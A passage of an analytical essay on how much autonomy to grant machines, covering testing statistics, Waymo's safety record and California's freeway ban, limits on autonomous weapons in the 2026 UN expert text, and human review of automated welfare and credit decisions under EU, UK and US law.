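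The rule fails against an enemy who adapts, because it assumes that future cases will come from the same mixture as the trials. Such an enemy looks for cases in which the machine fails and produces more of them. A drone might misidentify only 3 vehicles in 100,000 trials, all of them ambulances with a certain pattern of stripes. An enemy who wanted to provoke an atrocity or discredit the drone could paint that pattern on every ambulance in the city. The failure rate for ambulances might then be close to 100%, even though the testers ran the trials honestly and did the arithmetic correctly. Testers can hire people to attack the system to learn how hard its weaknesses are to find, but failing to find one doesn't put an upper limit on how often a determined enemy could make the system fail.

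### The evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good example of a system with accumulated evidence, because they drive a great deal and face few adversaries. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. Compared with human drivers, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 1,000 over the same distance, while its cars had fewer than 200.

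The evidence on injuries is strong, but the evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Even if nobody had died in those 270 million miles, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the national human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures provide little evidence about safety on a snowy country lane.

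A good average can also hide a particular weakness. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Some had driven past buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but "a majority" of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after that, according to its filing, as quoted in the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry has not yet reached a finding, but it shows why a repair needs fresh evidence, and why anyone deciding how much autonomy to allow around school buses should look at the record there rather than the average.

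### Precaution and the cost of delay

On the precautionary view, a machine should get no autonomy until its makers have shown it is safe. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes this further for software agents, arguing that people give up more control with each increase in autonomy and that the benefits do not make up for the added risk. Precaution puts the burden of proof on those who will profit from the machine and know most about it. It also protects people who never agreed to have an unproven machine tested on them.

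The objection to waiting is that people keep making mistakes in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of US road deaths that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built. In one scenario, driverless cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average driver, and were about 90% safer by 2035. They saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which saved 580,000. Across 500 possible futures, introducing the cars earlier always saved more lives in the long run.

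This argument depends on the cars already being safer when they go on sale, and a 10% advantage is almost impossible to establish beforehand. Even 8.8 billion miles of test driving, enough to measure the death rate to within 20%, could not reliably distinguish a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous. Kalra also thought a public backlash after one bad crash might stop the industry, and concluded that the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

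Strict precaution has the opposite problem. If nobody may use a system until its makers have proved it safe, and only large-scale use can prove that, nobody will ever use it. Waymo could not have driven its 270 million miles under such a rule.

The argument that delaying autonomy does harm is weaker outside road traffic. Pedestrians bear some of the risk of driverless cars, but they also benefit if the cars are safer than human drivers. Civilians near a target may get no such benefit from an autonomous weapon if the army would otherwise have stayed away. A fraud-detection program harms the families it wrongly accuses and mainly benefits the government by saving it money. Decision-support software can also provide some of the benefit without autonomy. If a program finds underpaid claims faster than caseworkers do, the agency can use its list immediately and leave the decisions to its staff.

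### Whether rivals' speed forces autonomy

The military version of the argument from delay is that a weapon that waits for a person's approval will lose to one that doesn't, so rivals will remove the person, and any country that refuses to follow will lose battles and soldiers. Longo notes that AI-assisted targeting in recent conflicts has already greatly shortened the time between collecting data and acting on it, often with little human oversight.

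The argument is convincing for a ship under missile attack, but much less so for a commander choosing which building to bomb. The commander may have hours of surveillance to consider and gains nothing from approving the strike in a tenth of a second. In many attacks, finding and reaching the target takes most of the time. The drone in the school-bus example flew for ten minutes, and a faster decision at the junction would have helped only if it was correct.

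Critics also point out that an advantage in speed disappears once both sides have it. Each side then has less time to notice a false alarm or a malfunction, and two automated systems could escalate a clash before anyone understood what had happened. Paul Scharre, who has written on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another.

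Supporters can reply that this is a reason for both sides to agree on restraint, not for one side to show it alone. This has some merit, because a state cannot easily inspect the software in a rival's weapons. But a rival's choices do not change what a weapon can recognise, and the duty to spare civilians still applies when the enemy ignores it. The need for speed is therefore a much better reason to let weapons stop incoming missiles and drones autonomously than to let them choose whom to attack. Radio jamming is a separate problem, because a drone that loses contact with its operator must either break off or continue alone, even when there is enough time for a human to decide.

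Removing people from the moment of action also gives them more to do before and after it. According to Baum and colleagues, Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder and people's attention drifts, so more of the control has to come from planning and learning. An army that automates its missile defence should expect to spend more staff time on rules and exercises, even though nobody approves each shot.

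### Staged grants and how they end

People can grant autonomy in stages instead of waiting for proof that a system is reliable or trusting a promise that it is. They first allow a little autonomy where mistakes will do limited harm, collect evidence, and then decide whether to allow more.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out such a system for driverless vehicles. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The permit covers only the conditions the manufacturer designed the vehicles for. A company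 that wants to drive in a larger area needs fresh approval first, as the state's utilities regulator explains in a letter about Waymo (CPUC, 2026).

The mileage requirement is lower than it looks. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury are compatible with up to 6,000 failures that cause injury per 100 million miles, almost 80 times the 77 reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. The test miles can reveal a car that is plainly unfit, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

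California can also take back part of a grant by limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather. On 11 November 2026, it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame earlier that month and one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said that the incident caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company had already paused freeway driving in May, after its cars entered other closed construction zones, and had begun to resume it by late July.

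Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets but continued its service on ordinary streets. This is a sensible way to withdraw autonomy, because the regulator acted on near misses without waiting for a worker to die, and it removed only the permission that the evidence had undermined. The sequence also suggests that the return in July came too early, or at least that nobody had tested the repair enough.

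A welfare agency could follow similar stages. At first the software would process the same cases as the caseworkers, who would decide without seeing its output. The agency would compare the two sets of decisions, then let the software make recommendations, and later let it approve simple claims. Before each stage, the agency would write down what would end the software's autonomy. Suppose it accepted an error rate of one in 10,000 and then found five errors in the first 10,000 decisions. If the true rate were that low, five or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such batches, so the agency should suspend the software's autonomy and investigate. Other triggers need no statistics, such as a major software update, a change in the benefit rules, or one mistake of a kind the agency had declared unacceptable.

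For weapons, the evidence for each stage would have to come mainly from exercises against people trying to fool the system. Because real enemies keep adapting, the permission should also expire on a set date unless new tests justify renewing it.

The right to withdraw autonomy is of little use if nobody can do the work without the machine. If a welfare agency dismisses its experienced caseworkers after its software has worked well for two years, it may then be unable to switch the software off without leaving thousands of families unpaid. The agency therefore needs to keep enough trained staff to take the decisions back, and give them enough real cases to stay in practice.

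## Setting limits on an autonomous weapon before it is used

People can control a weapon that chooses its own targets by deciding in advance where it may go, what it may attack and when it must stop. For example, a commander can choose which stretch of coast a Harpy NG searches and when it takes off, even though the crew that launches it does not pick the radar it will hit. Whether such choices give people enough control was a central question for the government experts who discussed autonomous weapons for the parties to the UN weapons convention. A transcript from their last session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the ICRC's view that the law of war requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC said the law does not necessarily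 require direct human control of the weapon itself.

### What each limit prevents and costs

*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), contains most of the limits that states discuss. Four of them restrict the scale of an operation: the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

Restricting an autonomous weapon to certain types of target keeps it from attacking objects whose status its sensors cannot determine. For example, it could be restricted to missile-guidance radars, which are military regardless of who is nearby, and kept from attacking pick-up trucks, which are military only while fighters are using them. This makes an enemy who fights from pick-up trucks harder to attack. The restriction also depends on the target profile, and a profile for tanks still matches a tank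 whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

Limiting a weapon to a set area lets people check that area beforehand for villages, hospitals and busy roads. However, a mobile target can drive out of the area, and a drone may not detect that it has left if the enemy is jamming its satellite navigation.

A time limit ends the weapon's search before the commander's information goes out of date. The Harpy NG can fly for nine hours, long enough for a market to open and close beneath it. But a short limit can miss targets that appear only briefly, and an enemy who knows that the weapon comes down after thirty minutes can keep a radar switched off until then.

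A cap on the number of attacks limits how often a weapon can repeat a mistake, since a fault in target recognition will probably recur. It also makes someone look at the situation again before the weapon continues. In defence, a cap can be dangerous. If a ship's system may shoot down only ten missiles, the eleventh will get through, and an attacker can use up the allowance with cheap decoys. The December draft included a limit on the number of attacks, but by the last session the Chair's suggested wording did not. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored.

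The December draft would also stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Without this rule, the weapon could undo the other limits. A weapon that keeps learning in the field also no longer matches the version that testers examined. However, the rule slows adaptation. If the enemy repaints its trucks, the drones cannot adjust until engineers retrain and retest the software.

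A way to deactivate the weapon lets people act on what they learn after launch. It usually needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the sender. The draft asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, so a drone that nobody can recall but that blows itself up after an hour would qualify. Self-destruction limits how long the danger lasts, but it would not protect a school bus that arrives in the first ten minutes.

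Three further measures come before mission planning. One is testing, which shows how often the sensors mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. A commander needs that figure to set the other limits sensibly, but testing takes time, and armies at war are short of it.

In a legal review, a government asks whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The review can keep an unlawful weapon out of an arsenal, but it cannot establish that a particular future attack will be lawful. The December draft also called for a review whenever a modification significantly affected how the weapon chose targets. For software, that could mean frequent reviews and delays. States conduct these reviews themselves, and the draft let them decide whether to share their methods.

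Training matters because a commander who wrongly believes that a drone recognises ambulances will set the wrong limits. The training in the draft covered operators and everyone in the responsible chain of command. A major software update can make earlier training obsolete, so training has to be repeated too.

### An invented example

Suppose that a commander sends a drone to find and attack military trucks. Two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of the search area per hour, and 0.5% of them match the drone's target profile. All these numbers are invented. The number of encounters with civilian vehicles is

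*N* = 2 × area × hours.

The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.005 × *N*, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995ᴺ.

| | Wide limits | Tight limits |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 25 square kilometres | 5 square kilometres |
| Duration | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Encounters | 200 | 10 |
| Expected wrongful attacks | 1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | About 5% |

The commander can achieve this improvement by limiting the weapon to a smaller area. To achieve it through better recognition, engineers would have to reduce false matches from 0.5% to 0.025%. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 12,000 test encounters without a false match to show that they had succeeded, compared with 600 for the original rate.

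But the drone will also find fewer military trucks in the smaller box. If the trucks are as evenly spread as the civilian vehicles, it will find one-twentieth as many, and the ratio of wrongful to lawful attacks will not change. Twenty small missions that together covered the original area and time would bring the expected number of wrongful attacks back to one. Tight limits help most when the commander puts the box where military trucks are common and civilians are rare, and checks again before each launch.

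The calculation assumes that the drone detects every vehicle and attacks every match, that traffic is steady, and that the 0.5% from the tests holds in the field. It also treats encounters as independent, which is doubtful. A farm truck that crosses four square kilometres counts as four encounters, but if the drone doesn't misidentify the truck from its shape the first time, it probably won't the fourth time either.

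Civilians who flee together break several of these assumptions. Suppose the 200 encounters come as ten convoys of twenty similar vehicles, all piled with mattresses, and the drone matches either a whole convoy or none of it. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still one. The chance of any wrongful attack falls to about 5%, but if it happens, the drone attacks twenty vehicles. A commander who looked only at the 5% would think the situation had become safer. A cap of one attack would prevent most of the harm in this case. With independent vehicles, the cap would not reduce the 63% chance of a first mistake, unless the drone had already used its one attack on a military truck.

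People fleeing also add to the traffic. If ten times as many civilian vehicles enter the area, there are 100 encounters and a 39% chance of at least one wrongful attack, even under the tight limits.

### The text that the experts adopted

On 4 September 2026, the experts adopted their report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus. It contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material that states could use in a treaty or another document. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

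The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the rest for the convention's parties a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons and includes prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. The December draft already covered all of these subjects, so the changes are in the details. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several of them.

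| | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts of the weapon** | "functionally integrated" | "operating together" |
| **Human role** | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
| **Law to comply with** | International law, in particular the law of war | The law of war only, according to Human Rights Watch, or "international law applicable in armed conflict", in the Chair's summary |
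| **Ethics** | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Dropped |
| **Design and development** | States must take the limits into account in both | Dropped |
| **Understanding the weapon** | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities and limits | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |

Dropping design and development from the requirements weakens the other limits. A commander cannot recall a drone designed without a receiver, or confine it to an area if its software cannot store a boundary. The change in the last row means that an army could meet the new requirement by providing a clear manual, even if the commander never read it.

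The new word order in the description of the human role leaves more room for safeguards built into software or mission plans. Israel explained that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could suggest that people must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human control is only one part of a broader set of controls. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

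The December draft told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures. The Chair removed the corresponding paragraph when he issued a revised draft on 3 September, during the final week, according to the United Nations transcript. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

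The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By August, a draft included these requirements, and ICRC (2026), commenting on it, linked them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The adopted text does not mention them. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, though it considers the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

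### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The experts adopted a description of the autonomous weapons to which limits would apply, without agreeing on everything it covers. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), examines the change in its wording from "functionally integrated" to "operating together". Under the old wording, a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch said the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because sensors, software and launchers can operate together in a loose network whose parts change from one attack to the next.

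The word "capable" widens the description further. Sari points out that, read literally, it could include equipment that merely might contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review the legality of that equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It isn't clear that the experts intended this. The breadth may be welcome to those who share CSIS's view that targeting software is itself a weapon system. But a system would be hard to test or review if nobody could list its parts in advance.

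Shortly before the report's adoption, In den Bosch said that, in his own reading, the description covers a system based on what it can do, regardless of its main function or its designers' intentions, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. He also said that the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" applies when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen the group, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the system works out which objects to attack, the description still covers the system.

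American definitions have a similar exclusion but base it on intended use. Under a 2026 Senate bill, a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has already selected. A drone with software that finds targets by itself could still be semi-autonomous under the bill if it is intended to attack only selected targets. The Chair's test of capability leaves less room for that argument. The difference matters because a software change can sometimes remove a restriction overnight.

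### Whether the text creates a new legal standard

Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that the text created no new obligations. It said that references to "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant, direct human control. It read "must" as describing duties a state already has, which may be fewer for countries such as Türkiye that have not joined Additional Protocol I. It also read the rule against changing mission parameters as allowing functions that a person has authorised beforehand, including navigation and self-protection. Self-protection could become a large exception if it allowed a drone to fire at anyone who threatened it.

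The United States had taken a similar position on the older wording. It called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term and denied that the law of war required it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia told the parties after the adoption that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control.

The ICRC also says that existing rules already require control over a weapon's effects, so the disagreement is about what those rules demand. It argued during the session that all the listed measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even though their details vary. Canada replied that the measures are not cumulative obligations and that the right ones depend on the context. Under Canada's reading, a state could set a time limit but no limit on area. The ICRC's position is stronger here because the measures name no maximum size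 or duration, so they already allow for differences between a ship and a town. But the text is not a treaty and does not settle the argument.

### The Red Cross proposals and the Pentagon's directive

ICRC (2026) recommends stricter limits than the experts did. Besides proposing a ban on targeting people, it recommends that autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature. The December draft said only "military objects", a term that can include a farmhouse while soldiers are using it as a command post. The ICRC's restriction would put an army at a real disadvantage, because the enemy could move into farmhouses to avoid autonomous weapons. The army could still attack the command post with a weapon that a person aims.

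Unlike the experts' text, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is binding, and it applies to the US armed forces. Just Security described an update to the directive as still pending in late July 2026. The White House's 90-day deadline for the update fell on 3 September, the day before the experts adopted their report. The January 2023 version requires testing under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and more testing after changes to the system. It also requires training, procedures for using each weapon, and controls that let trained operators see its status and switch its functions on and off. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders must follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

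The directive is stricter in one respect than the text the United States accepted in Geneva, because it covers the design and development of weapons as well as their use. It limits time and area, but it sets no general cap on the number of attacks and does not restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature.

A department can also rewrite its own directive more easily than states can amend a treaty. A week after the White House ordered the update, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what safeguards would apply if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The concern about testing is well founded, because the commander's limits in the invented example depend on the 0.5% figure. If the true figure is 2%, even the tight limits give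 an 18% chance of a wrongful attack.

### Proportionality after launch

Proportionality is especially hard to judge in advance, because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change after launch. Limits set beforehand work best for controlling civilian harm. A commander can imagine the worst situation the limits allow and tighten them until even that attack would be lawful. This is feasible on the open sea, but on a busy road the limits may have to be so tight that the weapon can't do anything useful.

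Limits help much less when the military advantage changes. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy rocket trucks that threaten a relief column, and accepts a small risk to farm workers nearby. An hour later, the column turns back. The drone's sensors detect no difference in the trucks, but destroying them now brings less military advantage, and the same risk to the workers may be excessive. Only someone who knows that the column has turned back and can still communicate with the drone can act on the change.

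During the last session, delegations discussed wording that would have people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicted autonomy and could not work in air defence, where a person has only seconds. It added that the law requires people to consider the effects they can expect, not to predict them perfectly. Britain likewise pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires judgements about expected harm and anticipated advantage.

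The law does rely on forecasts, but Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. If nobody is watching, that may never become apparent, and a state could comply with the wording while making the duty useless. This is a good reason to require supervision wherever the situation could change and a person would have time to respond.

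Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concludes that people cannot complete the duty to verify targets when they activate an autonomous weapon, because the duty applies to the actual target. Verification involves gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object. A commander can do much of this before launch, but if the weapon will select one of several trucks, nobody knows at that point which one it will attack.

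Limits set in advance come closest to being enough when everything that could match the target profile is military by nature, no civilians are nearby, and the mission will end before the reasons for it can change. A ship shooting down missiles on the open sea can meet these conditions, but a drone searching public roads for trucks cannot. For the drone, a person should confirm each target shortly before the attack and remain able to call it off.

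## Keeping a person in decisions about liberty, benefits and other rights

Decisions about benefits, jobs or detention are rarely too urgent for a person to make, but software may be cheaper or more accurate. The people affected may still feel entitled to a human decision, and legal scholars disagree about whether they are entitled to one.

### A human decision or a good one

Suppose a claimant called Marta receives €500 a month from her brother and passes it on to their mother's care home. A fraud program counts the deposits as income because it records the amount of each deposit but not its purpose. A caseworker who asked Marta about the money would learn that it was for her mother's care.

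Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the idea behind that conversation, which he calls individual justice. It means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Predictive software generalises. The German credit agency SCHUFA, for example, assigns people to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. With more data, an agency could compare Marta with people who resemble her more closely, but her score would still depend on what those people had done. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a similar objection to predictive algorithms in court, where the credibility of judgments has traditionally come from careful evaluation of the individual.

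People also generalise. A caseworker who has heard many false stories about generous brothers may not believe Marta's, and one with two hundred files on the desk may never ask her. Individual justice also conflicts with consistency, since an official who ignored earlier cases could treat two identical families differently. Binns's argument gives a reason to think that people can judge a case individually in a way that software cannot, but a claimant benefits only if the official does so.

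The law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for such a right: people decide more accurately overall, the person affected has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or too general, and machine decisions harm others. He finds that none supports the right in all cases. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?*, he argues instead for a claim "to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument".

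In statistics, a score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of 1,000 claims that a program scores at 70%, about 700 should turn out to contain an overpayment. Calibration can't show whether Marta is among the other 300. It is also a weak requirement by itself. If 5% of all claims contain an overpayment, a program that gives every claim a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish one claim from another. A right like Huq's would therefore also have to cover how well the program makes that distinction.

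Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes what is being decided. For Marta, the question of whether she has enough to live on becomes a question about deposits. But they also observe that people often review an algorithm's output badly, so adding a caseworker at the end may not restore what could not be counted.

Huq's position is more convincing when a rule depends on a few facts that the agency reliably records. For example, a program can work out from a date of birth whether someone has reached pension age, without a caseworker's judgement. Binns's position is more convincing when the rule depends on hardship, honesty or the reason for a payment. A human doesn't have to decide every part of Marta's claim, but it is not enough for the program to be accurate on average. Before she loses money, someone with the power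 to change the result should consider any relevant fact that the program cannot take into account.

### Reasons and appeals

Marta can explain the deposits only if she knows that they caused the problem, so a right to be heard is of little use without a right to reasons. Giving reasons also constrains the agency. Once it has accepted that money for a parent's care is not income, it will find it hard to deny the next family the same treatment. Even someone who has no error to correct may want to know why the state is taking their money, because without a reason they cannot argue with the decision.

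Agencies sometimes reply that explanations help people to cheat. If claimants learn that the program ignores deposits below €400, some will arrange deposits of €390. This is a fair reason not to publish every threshold in advance, but a much weaker one for refusing to tell Marta which deposits the accusation against her is based on.

Huq points out that appeals can increase the number of mistakes. His example is wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved and persuade fallible reviewers to raise them. The same could happen with benefits. Suppose a program cuts the payments of 10,000 families, 500 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 100 of the families whose payments were wrongly cut and 300 of those whose payments were rightly cut. Reviewers correctly restore payments to 80 families and mistakenly restore them to 90, so the total number of errors rises from 500 to 510.

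But counting all errors equally is misleading here. If wrongly cutting a family's income is ten times as bad as wrongly paying it, the appeals reduce the harm from 5,000 units to 4,290. Huq's example is more useful for showing that 400 families had a good case and never appealed. He concludes that review should examine how the tool performs overall and how it can improve. If several successful appeals involve care-home payments, for instance, the agency should search for every other family in the same position. It would still need individual appeals, because Marta's rent may be due long before an audit finishes.

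### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A welfare agency would normally need authorisation in law.

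An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also said its business partners made the actual decisions.

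The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court also found that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to do so. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Where national law authorises an automated decision, that law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result.

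Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how third parties used the scores. The ruling therefore depends on how officials use a score, and an official's signature may not be a sufficient defence. There is some uncertainty about how the ruling applies to a welfare agency that both calculates the score and makes the decision, because the agency has the information that the bank lacked. It is also hard to measure whether officials rely "strongly" on a score. If caseworkers agree with a program 95% of the time, they may be following it blindly, or the program may be right that often.

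In a later case about explanations, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of the judgment, explains that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may help. For Marta, a useful explanation would be that the program counted six deposits of €500 as income and would not have flagged her claim without them. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

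The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. An official opinion on the proposal recommended keeping Article 22's prohibition in principle. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text among EU governments appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their common position on 21 October. Article 22 remains in force unless the EU amends it. The change to the contract exception would matter more to banks than to welfare agencies.

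Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The article does not generally require a person to approve each result.

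It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them independently accepted one false match in ten, together they would accept one in a hundred, but both may misjudge the same blurred photograph. The law can also waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate, although a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty in these areas.

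These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments that, according to its *AI Act* (2026), keep the law's main provisions while making compliance easier. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main group of high-risk systems. Until then, people in Marta's position must rely mostly on the GDPR and national law.

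### The British and American rules

Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive rule. Most of the Act's data-protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the changes as turning "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter restrictions.

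The new law counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, says the person involved must review the decision while they can still change it, have the authority to do so, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. They must do this in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Having designed the software is not enough either. A personnel manager who examines an employee's attendance records before issuing a warning is meaningfully involved, even if an automated clock flagged the lateness.

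Many employers fall short of this. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a study of recruitment, the regulator ICO describes a manager whose software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications carefully and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager therefore decides on the green applicants but only clicks through the software's decisions on the red ones. The study also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

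Under the British rule, someone whose case gets meaningful human involvement loses the special safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to demand human intervention. That makes sense if the involvement was real, but an applicant cannot tell from a rejection letter whether anyone read the application. Marta could not tell either, although she would normally have a separate right to appeal against a benefits decision.

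The details may still change. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO planned to finish its guidance on AI and automated decisions in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, described it as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027.

In the United States, a much older law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, fits Marta's case better. It is still in force and covers agencies that compare databases to find overpayments in federal benefit programmes. An agency generally may not cut someone's payments because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and how to contest it, and allowed time for a reply, by default 30 days. To verify a match, the agency must investigate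 how much income was involved, when the person had it, and whether they had access to it for their own use, and this last check would clear Marta.

The Act does not require a human to do the verifying, and an agency's data board can waive verification for some information it considers highly reliable. The Act also does not cover every kind of risk score. But it specifies which facts an agency must establish before acting, and this may protect a claimant better than a general requirement that a human be involved.

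### One suspected overpayment under four designs

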